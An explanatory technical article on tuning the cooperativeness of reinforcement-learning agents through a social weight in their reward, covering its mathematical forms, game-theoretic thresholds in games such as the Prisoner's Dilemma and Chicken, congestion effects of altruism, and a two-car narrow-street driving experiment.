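# Tuning the cooperativeness of learned agents through a social weight in their reward

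## What a social weight in a reward function is

A social weight is a number in a learning agent's reward function that sets how much the reward depends on how well other agents or people do. At zero, the reward depends only on the agent's own results. As the weight rises, the results of others count for more, and the agent may learn to behave differently towards others. Researchers have used social weights to train simulated cars, agents that harvest a shared resource, and agents that bargain.

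Two cars meet on a residential street where parked cars line both kerbs, and the lane is too narrow for them to pass except where a gap lets one pull over. Neither driver has priority and the two cannot talk, so they must negotiate "without knowing if the other vehicle is going to stop or go", as the engineer Christoph Killing put it in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Research Could Help Solve Last Mile Delivery Challenges*. A developer training the software that drives one of the cars can use a social weight, written c, to make it more willing to yield. The weight is the share of the car's reward that comes from the other car's speed instead of its own. Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021) used this weight in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, where they called it a cooperativeness parameter.

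### Learning from reward when others are learning too

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which in modern work is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards slightly less than early ones. The developer writes the formula for the reward, and the agent learns its behaviour through training. The car on the narrow street, for example, learns to give way if doing so brings more reward than pressing on. A social weight therefore affects behaviour only indirectly, and developers have to find out by experiment how a given change in c affects driving.

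With several agents, the set-up becomes a Markov game. It consists of a set of states (where the cars are and how fast they are moving), a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how the state changes once all have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. The game is fully cooperative if every agent receives the same reward, and zero-sum if one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Most real situations lie between the two. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses Thomas Schelling's term for these, mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The narrow street is an example, because both drivers lose from a crash or a standstill, but each would rather go first.

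Agents often learn such games by self-play, in which the partners or opponents are copies of the agent itself. Tang (2020), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, trained simulated cars to merge through repeated rounds of self-play. With this method, the developer doesn't have to write a model of the other driver by hand, but an agent may learn to deal only with drivers like itself.

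### Three ways to write the weight

The plainest version is a linear mix of the two outcomes:

reward = (1 − c) × own + c × other's

Killing and colleagues used this form with the two cars' speeds as the outcomes and c ranging from 0 to 0.5. A car at c = 0 earns reward only for its own progress, while a car at c = 0.5 is indifferent to which car goes first. Other designs could extend the range to c = 1, where the agent's own outcome no longer affects its reward.

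Suppose a car loses 4 units of progress by pulling over and the other car gains 6. Pulling over raises the first car's reward when c × 6 exceeds (1 − c) × 4, that is, when c is above 0.4. The choice depends on c through the ratio c/(1 − c), which is the value of one unit of the other car's outcome in units of the first car's.

Some studies use only two settings of the social weight. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained bargaining agents either on their own reward or on the sum of both agents' rewards, and noted that both are cases of the general formula αR_A + βR_B. For agent A, the selfish setting has α = 1 and β = 0, and the prosocial setting has both at 1. Apart from a factor of two, the prosocial reward is the linear mix at c = 0.5.

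Much of the driving literature writes the weight as an angle instead:

reward = cos φ × own + sin φ × others'

The angle φ is the agent's Social Value Orientation (SVO), a term from psychology. At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it gives both outcomes equal weight, and at 90° it is purely altruistic. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (Crosato and colleagues, 2022) uses this whole range for a car that meets a pedestrian. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) covers only 0° to 45°, the range Killing and colleagues chose in the linear form.

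The two forms have the same ratio of weights when tan φ = c/(1 − c), so this equation converts one form into the other. The table gives some values of c and φ, and the weights that the angle form puts on each outcome.

| c | φ | Weight on own (cos φ) | Weight on other's (sin φ) | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.3° | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 14.0° | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1.21 |
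| 0.3 | 23.2° | 0.92 | 0.39 | 1.31 |
| 0.4 | 33.7° | 0.83 | 0.55 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 71.6° | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column matters because driving rewards nearly always contain more than the two weighted terms. In the linear form the two weights always add up to 1, while in the angle form their sum grows to 1.41 at 45° and then shrinks again. If the reward contained nothing else, this would not change the best policy, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the order of the options unchanged. Killing and colleagues, however, added two terms that do not depend on c, a bonus of 8 for getting through and a collision penalty equal to the car's own speed, with a minimum of 3.

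If two cars both move at 8 metres per second and the reward at each step is one tenth of the mixed speed, the linear form gives 0.8 per step for any value of c. The penalty for a collision at that speed then equals the reward from ten steps of driving. In the angle form at 45°, each step earns 1.13, so the same penalty equals the reward from only about seven steps. Turning the angle from 0° to 45° would therefore make the car more considerate, but it would also reduce the collision penalty by about 30 per cent relative to the reward for progress. If the crash rate then changed, it would be hard to tell which of the two changes was responsible. Dividing the reward by cos φ + sin φ removes the problem. Cao and colleagues took a comparable precaution when they scaled their selfish and prosocial rewards to run from 0 to 1.

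The angle form has an advantage over the linear mix when the social weight is negative. An agent with a negative φ gains when others lose. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) included such agents. At −45°, an agent's reward is proportional to its own payoff minus the other's, which is a pure contest for relative advantage. The linear mix can express mild spite with a negative c, but it never quite reaches a pure contest, because its weights must add up to 1 and those of a pure contest add up to 0.

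Both forms also need a rule for combining several others' rewards into one number. *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving*, a 2024 paper on car control, counts only the vehicle behind as the other. Madhushani and colleagues take the average over all the other players. With an average, 45° no longer means that everyone counts equally. In a five-player game, it gives each of the four others a quarter of the agent's own weight, and equal weight for all five would need an angle of about 76°, or c = 0.8.

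McKee and colleagues wrote the weight in a third way, as a target:

reward = own − w × |target angle − observed angle|

The observed angle measures how rewards were split. It is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, so an agent that gets 8 while the others average 2 observes an angle of 14°. The target angle is the agent's SVO, and w sets how strongly the agent is penalized for deviating from it. McKee and colleagues chose w by trial for each game. The agent's own reward always counts in full, even at a target of 90°, and a penalty is subtracted from it whenever the observed angle differs from the target.

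This makes the target form a different kind of motive, as a choice between two splits shows. In one, the agent gets 10 and the other gets 0; in the second, each gets 4. The linear mix at c = 0.5 gives the lopsided split a higher reward because its total is larger. Under the target form at 45°, the lopsided split earns 10 − 45w and the equal one earns 4, so the agent does better with equal shares once w exceeds about 0.13 per degree. A split of 0 and 10 also misses the target by 45°, so the penalty is the same for giving everything away as for keeping everything. Under the linear mix at c = 0.5, those two splits are worth the same, and both are worth more than the equal one. With a large enough w, an agent that is ahead under the target form could gain by throwing away some of its own reward. The observed angle depends only on proportions, so a split of 80 and 20 and a split of 8 and 2 count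 as equally fair.

An SVO of "45°" can therefore mean that an agent wants to maximise the joint total or that it wants equal shares, and only the formula shows which. A paper's wording is not always a reliable guide. Madhushani and colleagues use the term "target angle", but they reward their agents with the cosine and sine mix.

### From the SVO ring to the reward function

Psychologists described social preferences as an angle long before engineers did. They wanted to know what people prefer for themselves and for others, apart from what they expect others to do, so they gave people choices in which one person alone decides how much each of two people receives. *Toward a Model of Interpersonal Motivation in Experimental Games* (Griesinger and Livingston, 1973) represents these choices on a plane, with the payoff to oneself on the horizontal axis and the payoff to the other on the vertical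 axis. A person's preference is a direction on this plane, described by a single parameter, the relative weight on the two outcomes. The types that earlier researchers had named, such as the individualist and the competitor, correspond to particular angles on a ring.

Wim Liebrand turned the ring into a test in 1984, and Liebrand and Charles McClintock published a computerised version in 1988. It consists of 24 choices between two payoff pairs. In a sample from UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, the chooser gains $14.50 and the other person loses $3.90, or the chooser gains $13.00 and the other person loses $7.00. The second option is worse for both people and appeals only to someone who cares about being ahead, since it widens the gap from $18.40 to $20.00. In the angle form, a person would need an SVO below about −26° to prefer it. The 24 choices together give an estimate of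 the person's angle.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, later offered a shorter test with a finer scale. Across the tests they ran on 56 people at a European university, about 59 per cent were prosocial, 35 per cent were individualistic, and only a few were competitive. They also criticised earlier tests for grouping people who maximise the joint total with people who want equal shares, and added questions to separate the two. The reward formulas later inherited the same ambiguity.

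According to *RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024), Schwarting and colleagues brought the ring into autonomous driving, combining it with game theory to control a car and estimate the intentions of human drivers. Others then applied it to reinforcement learning. McKee and colleagues drew on another idea from social psychology, interdependence theory, which holds that people in a game act on their own valuation of the payoffs rather than on the payoffs given in the rules. Reinforcement learning already had a way to change an agent's payoffs like this, since researchers often add an intrinsic reward, supplied by the designer, to the reward from the environment.

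Researchers estimate a person's SVO angle from their choices, with some error, but a designer sets an artificial agent's angle before training. At the start of each experiment, the designer doesn't yet know whether the trained agent will behave as a person with that angle would.

### What "cooperative" can mean

Writers on these agents use "cooperative" to mean at least four things, and a social weight directly sets only how much the agent values another's outcome. Even in people, that valuation only loosely predicts behavior. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take their test and then play one anonymous round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The correlation between a person's angle on the test and the choice to cooperate was 0.24.

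A car can yield for reasons other than its social weight. Crosato and colleagues chose positive angles so that their car would yield to a pedestrian where safety required it, but a car at c = 0 may also brake for an oncoming car because a collision would reduce its own reward. A considerate car also need not always yield. If the oncoming car has already pulled into a gap, it is more considerate to drive through promptly, since stopping as well helps nobody.

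A third use of the word "cooperative" concerns influence over others. Toghi and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, argued that human drivers differ too much in their SVO for anyone to count on their goodwill, and that autonomous cars should instead guide traffic towards a better result for all. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) goes further and has the cars learn to form alliances and influence human drivers for the benefit of the group. A car that slows the traffic behind it so that another can merge is cooperative in this sense.

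Lastly, coordination is an ability, and a higher social weight gives agents only a motive to coordinate. They still need signals, conventions or practice to do it. Two cars with c = 0.5 on the narrow street are each willing to let the other go first, so they may both pull over, or both set off again at the same moment. The bargaining agents of Cao and colleagues faced a similar difficulty. They had to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each had information only about what the items were worth to itself. An agent that earns the sum of both rewards does best when each item goes to the agent that values it more, but it cannot reliably divide the items that way until it finds out the other's values.

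### One agent per setting, or one policy for all settings

To compare several weights, a designer can train a separate agent for each. McKee and colleagues gave every agent in a population of 30 a fixed angle and drew five at a time to play together. Madhushani and colleagues also fixed each agent's angle, and trained each agent on a billion frames of play. They had agents play with copies of themselves half the time and with the rest of the population the other half, because an agent that meets only its own copies has skewed incentives.

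Killing and colleagues instead trained a conditioned policy, a single network that receives c as one of its inputs. They drew a value of c at random between 0 and 0.5 for each of the two cars, and each car could observe its own value but not the other's. The cars could therefore differ in cooperativeness even though they ran on the same network, and the network was trained at each setting of c with partners whose settings varied.

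An operator can change the social weight c of a conditioned policy after training, without retraining it, at least within the range of values the network was trained on. A conditioned policy also allows a cleaner comparison between values of c. Two separately trained agents may differ because of their social weights or because of chance in training, and a researcher needs several runs per setting to tell which. If each agent also trained only against copies of itself, changing c changes its partner too. The experiment then measures the effect of making every car more considerate, which may be quite different from the effect of changing one car.

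## What game theory predicts when the weight changes

Game theorists study a social weight, c, by replacing each player's payoff with an effective payoff, (1 − c) × own + c × other's, and working out what players who maximise effective payoffs would do. They usually predict an equilibrium, a set of choices in which every player's choice is a best response, meaning that it gives that player the highest effective payoff given what the others do. When players have only a few actions, the prediction often stays the same over a range of c and then changes abruptly at a threshold. In the examples below, both players have the same c unless the text gives two values.

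### The Prisoner's Dilemma changes in steps

In Madhushani and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

| What the players do | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Effective payoff | At c = 0.3 | At c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
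| Only the other defects | 0 | 5 | 5c | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Only this player defects | 5 | 0 | 5(1 − c) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against a defector, cooperating brings 5c and defecting brings 1, so cooperating is better once c exceeds 0.2. Against a cooperator, cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 5(1 − c), so cooperating is better once c exceeds 0.4. Both players therefore defect below 0.2, for a combined 2, and cooperate above 0.4, for a combined 6.

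Between the two thresholds, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. This makes the game Chicken, in which each player would rather hold out while the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. In equilibrium one player cooperates and the other defects, for a joint payoff of 5. The same two equilibria hold at c = 0.21 and at c = 0.39, so a designer who moved the weight between these values might see no change.

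Two identical players may have no way to settle which of them cooperates. They can then reach a third equilibrium in which each cooperates at random with probability 5c − 1, which rises linearly from 0 at c = 0.2 to 1 at c = 0.4. At c = 0.3 each player cooperates half the time, and their joint payoff averages 4.5, compared with 5 when exactly one cooperates.

The general thresholds use four payoffs: T (5, for defecting alone), R (3, for mutual cooperation), P (1, for mutual defection) and S (0, for cooperating alone). Cooperating is the better choice against a defector when c exceeds (P − S)/(T − S), and against a cooperator when c exceeds (T − R)/(T − S). *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) gives equivalent formulas for a weight written as c/(1 − c), and calls P − S the fear of being exploited and T − R the temptation to defect.

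In the game above, temptation is larger than fear. With payoffs of 4, 0, 5 and 2 for R, S, T and P, fear is larger and the thresholds change places. Cooperating then pays against a cooperator from c = 0.2 but against a defector only from c = 0.4. In between, each player does best by doing the same as the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. (One of Hashidate's propositions has this case the wrong way round, with certain cooperation at low altruism, although a selfish player always defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma.)

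Expectations also matter, particularly for agents that cannot observe each other's weights, like the cars on the narrow street. In the first game, a player that expects the other to cooperate with probability q needs a c above 0.2 + 0.2q to cooperate, so the more cooperation it expects, the higher its c must be. In the second game the threshold is 0.4 − 0.2q, which falls as the player expects more cooperation. Hashidate shows that when fear exceeds temptation, a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can both exist even if the players hold the same, correct beliefs about how altruistic people are. Cooperation that rests on beliefs can also collapse if the players do not trust those beliefs enough.

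Sometimes the weight changes how easily players reach the better equilibrium without changing the equilibria themselves. In Madhushani and colleagues' version of Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 4 each, a lone cooperator gets 0, and a defector gets 2 whatever the other does. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every c below 1, because a player who starts cooperating alone lowers its effective payoff from 2 to 2c. However, a player needs to believe that the other will cooperate with probability at least (1 − c)/2 before it cooperates too. This threshold is 50 per cent for a selfish player and 25 per cent for a player at c = 0.5. This fits a result cited in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), that a reward tied to the group's average helped learning agents reach the better equilibrium in Stag Hunt.

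### Too much consideration in Chicken

Madhushani and colleagues' version of Chicken resembles the meeting on the narrow street. If both players yield, they get 3 each. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 5. If neither yields, both get 0. The pair gets the highest total, 7, when exactly one yields.

If the other player holds out, yielding has an effective payoff of 2 + 3c and holding out has 0, so yielding is better at any c from 0 to 1. If the other player yields, yielding brings 3 and holding out brings 5 − 3c, so yielding is better only when c exceeds 2/3. At lower weights, the pure-strategy equilibria are those in which one player yields and the other holds out.

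At c = 0.5 the players' interests no longer conflict but, like the two cars on the narrow street, they still have to settle who yields. If they act at random, each yields with probability (2 + 3c)/4 in equilibrium. Selfish players therefore yield half the time, and both hold out in a quarter of their meetings. At c = 0.5 each player yields with probability 7/8, both hold out in fewer than 2 per cent of meetings, and the average joint payoff rises from 5 to 6.125. The weight prevents most of the collisions but doesn't settle who goes first, and both players yield in 77 per cent of meetings.

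Above c = 2/3, yielding is a dominant choice, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. Both players therefore always yield to benefit the other, but neither uses the turn it is given, so their joint payoff is 6 instead of the 7 they could have.

By the general formula, mutual yielding is an equilibrium only if c exceeds (T − R)/(T − S). This threshold is above 0.5 whenever the pair would do better with only one player yielding. In two-player games of this kind, then, both players yield with certainty only if they value the other's outcome more than their own. Killing and colleagues kept c between 0 and 0.5 for their cars, which rules out that outcome but not frequent double yielding by players who act at random.

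Unequal weights can do better than equal ones here. If one player has c = 0 and the other has c = 0.8, the first always goes, the second always yields, and the pair gets the full 7, of which the selfish player receives 5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same weights would give the selfish player 5 and the considerate one nothing, a lower total than if both cooperated.

### Splitting ten units

The linear mix has a different limit in bargaining. A proposer offers a responder some part of 10 units. If the responder accepts, they divide the units that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing.

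If the proposer offers x and the responder accepts, the proposer's effective payoff is (1 − c)(10 − x) + cx. Each extra unit offered changes this payoff by 2c − 1, so the proposer keeps as much as it can when c is below 0.5 and offers all 10 when c is above 0.5. At c = 0.5, it is indifferent between all splits.

For the responder, accepting is worth (1 − c)x + c(10 − x). With c between 0 and 1, this is positive even for an offer of nothing, because the responder values what the proposer keeps. A considerate responder therefore cannot credibly threaten to refuse. For a spiteful responder with c = −0.2, accepting is worth 1.4x − 2, so it can credibly threaten to refuse any offer below about 1.43, and a selfish proposer who knows this offers just enough to be accepted. The spiteful responder ends up with more than a considerate one would, which gives owners a reason to choose spiteful agents.

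A linear weight never produces a stable even split in this game. The effective payoff is linear in x, so its maximum is always at one end. A very spiteful responder can push the offer towards 5, but the offer reaches 5 only in the pure contest at −45°, which the linear mix cannot represent.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in 1999 that does produce even splits. In their model of inequity aversion, a player dislikes being behind and also, usually less strongly, dislikes being ahead:

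reward = own − a × (other's − own) when behind

reward = own − b × (own − other's) when ahead

The linear mix equals own − c × (own − other's). In this form, inequity aversion is a linear mix whose weight c is b when the player is ahead and −a when it is behind. A proposer with b above 0.5 raises its offer until the shares are equal and then stops, because any further unit would put it behind. A responder with a = 0.2 refuses offers below 1.43, as the spiteful responder does, but it may be generous when it is ahead.

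Willis and colleagues describe a version for learning agents, which penalizes an agent for earning less than the average. This can work well if the agents can punish each other, since those who fall behind then have a motive to punish whoever is profiting at their expense.

Applying the weight to the logarithms of the payoffs also avoids the jump from offering nothing to offering everything. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) proposes this because maximising a plain sum can lead to very unequal results. A logarithm rises steeply near zero, so giving a little to a player who has almost nothing raises the weighted sum a lot. If the proposer maximises (1 − c) × log(own) + c × log(other's), its best offer is 10c. The table compares the offers under the three rules when the responder accepts anything.

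| Rule | Offer at 0.25 | Offer at 0.5 | Offer at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mix, weight c | 0 | any | 10 |
| Inequity aversion, dislike of being ahead b | 0 | any up to 5 | 5 |
| Mix of logarithms, weight c | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

Logarithms, however, work only with positive payoffs, and the results depend on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above leaves the linear threshold for mutual cooperation at 0.4, but the threshold with logarithms becomes about 0.23. Adding 10 instead gives a logarithmic threshold of about 0.35. In games that last many steps, Xu and colleagues apply the logarithm to each player's expected total rather than to each step's reward, so that agents can also reach a fair result by taking turns.

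### When the choice is a quantity

When agents choose from a continuous range, as drivers do with speed and firms do with output, a social weight can have a gradual effect. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If each firm weighs the other's profit by c and its own by 1 − c, each produces (1 − c)/(3 − 2c). This is a third of a unit at c = 0, 0.3 at c = 0.25 and a quarter at c = 0.5, where their joint profit is highest. As output gradually falls over this range, the price rises from 0.33 to 0.5, because the weight takes account of the other firm's profit but not the customers' interests.

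Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, studied a wide class of these games, in which each player's cost is a quadratic function of both players' choices. Engineers use such games to plan the paths of two vehicles together. As the players' SVOs change, the equilibrium moves along a curve from the ordinary selfish equilibrium towards one where each player minimises only the other's cost. The curve stays within a limited region in some games, but in others the equilibrium choices grow without limit near certain SVOs between 0° and 90°. Calderone and Oishi warn that designers may hit on these SVOs by accident while trying out different degrees of cooperation.

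For example, suppose one player chooses x and has cost 2x² + 2xy + 0.75y² − 2x, while the other chooses y and has cost 2y² + 2xy + 0.75x² + 2y. With the linear mix, the equilibrium is x = 2(1 − c)/(2 − 2.5c) and y = −x.

| c | Equilibrium x | Cost to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | −1.33 |
| 0.75 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.79 | 16.80 | 178.08 |

Raising c to 0.5 lowers both players' costs to the best joint result. At c = 0.8 there is no equilibrium, because the players react too strongly to each other. When one moves by one unit, the other's best response is to move 2/(4 − 2.5c) units in the opposite direction. This is half a unit at c = 0, so a disturbance dies out, but at c = 0.8 it is a full unit, so the reactions no longer shrink.

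### How much weight removes a dilemma

One can also look for the smallest weight that makes a good outcome stable, rather than choosing a weight and finding the equilibrium. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds α times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total payoff is an equilibrium in which no player acts at random.

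The selfishness level is calculated from the ways a single player could profit by leaving such an outcome. Each way has a ratio, the player's gain divided by the resulting loss to the total, and the selfishness level is the largest of these ratios. If several outcomes qualify, it is the lowest of their results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who leaves mutual cooperation gains 2 while the total falls from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2. For two players, a selfishness level of α corresponds to a share of c = α/(1 + 2α), which here is 0.4, the same threshold as before.

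For some games the selfishness level is infinite. Apt and Schäfer's examples include a model of the tragedy of the commons, in which users exhaust a shared resource, and Cournot competition, the type of game the two firms above play. In these games, no weight short of caring about everyone equally makes the best outcome stable. A smaller weight may still improve the outcome, as it does for the firms, whose joint profit rises well before c reaches 0.5.

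Willis and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires cooperation to be the best choice whatever the others do. In their setup, each player signs a contract to keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. With two players, each receives s × its own reward + (1 − s) × the other's, which is the linear mix with c = 1 − s. Because the contract actually transfers reward between players, even selfish players may have reason to sign it, whereas Willis and colleagues point out that they may have no such reason to adopt a social weight.

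Neither measure captures the difficulty in Chicken. Its selfishness level, as Apt and Schäfer define it, is 0 because the outcome in which one player yields is already an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues exclude the game from their definition of a social dilemma because the total payoff is lower when both players yield than when only one does. A designer who relied on either measure would conclude that the narrow street needed no social weight, although selfish drivers who had no way to agree on who goes first would often collide there.

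The weight needed for cooperation can also depend on the number of players. In a public goods game, players contribute to a common pot, and the contributions are multiplied by m and shared equally among all n players. Contributing one unit lowers the contributor's own payoff by 1 − m/n and raises every other player's by m/n. If c applies to the average of the others' payoffs, contributing increases a player's weighted reward once c exceeds 1 − m/n. With a multiplier of 2, this threshold is 0.5 for four players and 0.8 for ten. A weight that worked in a small test could therefore be too low for a larger group.

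The weight needed for cooperation also depends on which players it covers. Willis and colleagues compared versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and brings others 3 in total. With two players, c has to reach 0.25. With three players, it has to reach 0.4 if it is split equally between the other two. But if all of the benefit goes to one neighbour, a contract that links each player's reward only to that neighbour's lowers the requirement to 0.25.

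These calculations need a table of payoffs, which most environments for learning agents don't have. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimated the self-interest level by training agents in games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments. Some of the games turned out not to be social dilemmas. In the rest, agents trained at the estimated level reached equilibria with good results for the group.

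### When altruism makes equilibria worse

Over-yielding occurs only when players value others above themselves. Altruism can also do harm at lower weights, because considerate players may be unwilling to leave a bad arrangement. Suppose two firms share a warehouse that costs 6, paying 3 each, while another is available for 1. A selfish firm would move out and pay 1, and the other would soon follow. A firm with c = 0.4 also counts the cost to its partner, who would be left paying all 6, so its effective cost of moving is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3, the same as staying. Both firms can therefore remain in the expensive warehouse, even though moving together would save them 5 in total.

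The example is a two-player version of one in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011). The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For two selfish players who share costs this way, it can reach 2. At c = 0.4 it can reach 6, and it grows without limit as c approaches 0.5.

Chen and colleagues also report a bound for congestion games, in which players choose roads or machines that become slower as more players use them. If delays grow linearly and each player is large enough to affect the others, the price of anarchy is (5 − c)/(2 − c), where c is the weight on the sum of the others' costs. It rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for players who care about everyone equally. Even players with identical aims can get stuck in a poor outcome if none of them can improve the total by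 moving alone.

These results concern the worst equilibrium; the best one tends to improve with altruism. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014), a longer version of the work, explains that both effects arise because an altruistic player "accepts more states of the game as 'stable'", including both good and bad ones. Altruism does not always make the worst equilibrium worse. If there are very many drivers, each too small to affect traffic alone, and all are equally altruistic, the price of anarchy with linear delays falls from 4/3 to 1 as altruism rises. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study showing which pattern is more common.

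Mixing altruistic and selfish drivers creates a separate problem. Suppose half of all drivers can take either a 10-minute highway or a side street, which takes 20 minutes times the share of all traffic that uses it. The other half can take the side street or a 19-minute detour. If everyone is selfish, the first half can use the highway and the second half the side street, and every trip takes 10 minutes.

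If the second half is instead fully altruistic, each of these drivers would count 20 minutes for the side street, 10 for its own trip and 10 for the total delay it causes others, so it prefers the 19-minute detour. Selfish drivers then move from the highway to the side street until the side street is as slow as before. Their trips get no shorter, and the average trip takes 14.5 minutes.

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proved how much harm this can do on networks built by joining roads in series and in parallel. With linear delays, the total delay in mixed traffic can be up to 1.5 times that of all-selfish traffic. The worst case occurs when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and the harm disappears as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1. A gradual introduction of considerate self-driving cars would pass through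 that middle range. However, this is a worst-case result, and in the example it depends on the two groups having different roads to choose from. Earlier work cited by Brown found that altruists never make congestion worse on networks of parallel roads that are open to everyone. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, looked for conditions that guarantee altruistic drivers help.

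### From equilibria to learned behaviour

At an equilibrium, no player has a reason to change strategy, but learning agents may not reach one. Hoefer and Skopalik found in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that equilibria in which no player randomizes are often absent when some players are altruistic, though they always exist if delays grow linearly. A game can also have several equilibria. On the narrow street, either car may yield in equilibrium, and which one does so after training can depend on chance or on small differences in what the cars observe.

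Even a single equilibrium may be hard to learn. At c = 0.21 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a defector gives an effective payoff of 1.05, and defecting gives 1. An agent that learns from noisy rewards could easily miss this small difference, so the sudden changes in behaviour that the theory predicts may be gradual in practice, or happen at somewhat different values of c. A conditioned policy could make them even more gradual, since one network has to represent the behaviour at every setting.

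Chen and colleagues doubted that players with limited computing power would find an equilibrium, and they extended their bounds to cover some forms of learning. The bounds hold on average for any process in which a player's regret shrinks towards zero over time. Regret is how much better the player would have done with the best single fixed choice. It may not shrink this way when neural networks train against other networks that are also changing.

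Repeating the game also complicates the predictions. If players know how many rounds they will play, Willis and colleagues' threshold is the same as for a single round, because defecting gives a higher reward in the last round and therefore in each earlier one. If the game has no known end, even selfish players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defectors. A trained agent may therefore cooperate at a low c because it has learned to avoid retaliation, or defect at a high c because it has not found the better equilibrium.

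## The narrow-street driving experiment

Killing and colleagues presented their narrow-street experiment at a robotics conference in 2021 and reported that tuning the social weight produced a "corresponding and interpretable change" in how cooperatively a car drives.

### Two cars and three decisions

The simulated road is straight, with six to eight parked cars at random positions along each kerb. Two cars approach each other in a shared lane. Each can pull into gaps on its right but not on its left, and neither can reverse. No central system coordinates the cars.

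Each car has simulated ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance, and a radar, which also measures relative speed. These sensors leave blind spots, as they would on a real car. The network that drives the car also receives the car's own position, steering, acceleration and value of c. The network has no memory, so it receives several recent observations at once, as Killing told the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. It can use these to detect, for example, that the oncoming car has begun to slow down.

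The network makes one of three decisions, which a conventional controller turns into steering and throttle commands. A car can follow the shared lane with a target speed of 8 metres per second. It can pull over to the right, slowing to 2 metres per second, or to a stop if the next parked car is less than 10 metres ahead. Or it can brake to a halt in the shared lane. Braking can also help a car go first. In one of Killing and colleagues' examples, a car stops in the lane so that the other car will pull into a gap and let it drive on.

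Each car makes a new decision after a random delay of 0.2, 0.25 or 0.3 seconds. Like a human driver, neither car can tell when the other last made a decision. Two cars at full speed would cover the last 80 metres between them in 5 seconds, which gives each about 20 decisions. Each car can therefore react to what the other has started to do, unlike in a game of Chicken with a single choice.

### What the weight changes in the reward

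The reward depends on what happens at each step, with speeds in metres per second.

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The other car is within 80 metres | ((1 − c) × own speed + c × other's speed) / 10 |
| The other car is farther away | own speed / 10 |
| The car gets through | +8 |
| The car has a collision | minus its own speed, or −3 if it is slower than 3 |
| Time runs out | −3 |

Suppose the cars are close, and one drives at 8 metres per second while the other stands still. A car earns 0.8 × (1 − c) per step if it drives and 0.8 × c if it waits, so going first earns it 0.8 × (1 − 2c) more per step than yielding. The difference is 0.8 at c = 0, 0.32 at c = 0.3 and zero at c = 0.5. If both cars stop, neither earns anything, so even a car at c = 0.5 earns 0.4 less per step than if one of them drove.

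These figures overstate what a car loses by waiting. It still drives the rest of the street afterwards, so it still gets much of its reward for progress, only later. How much it loses by waiting then depends mostly on how steeply training discounts later rewards.

The weight c applies only to the two speeds. At any value of c, a car gets the bonus of 8 for its own arrival and nothing for the other car's. The speed term makes a car at c = 0.5 indifferent to which car goes first, but the bonus may still give even the most cooperative car some reason to go first. If training discounted rewards by 1 per cent per step, for example, waiting for 20 steps would lower the value of the bonus by about 1.5.

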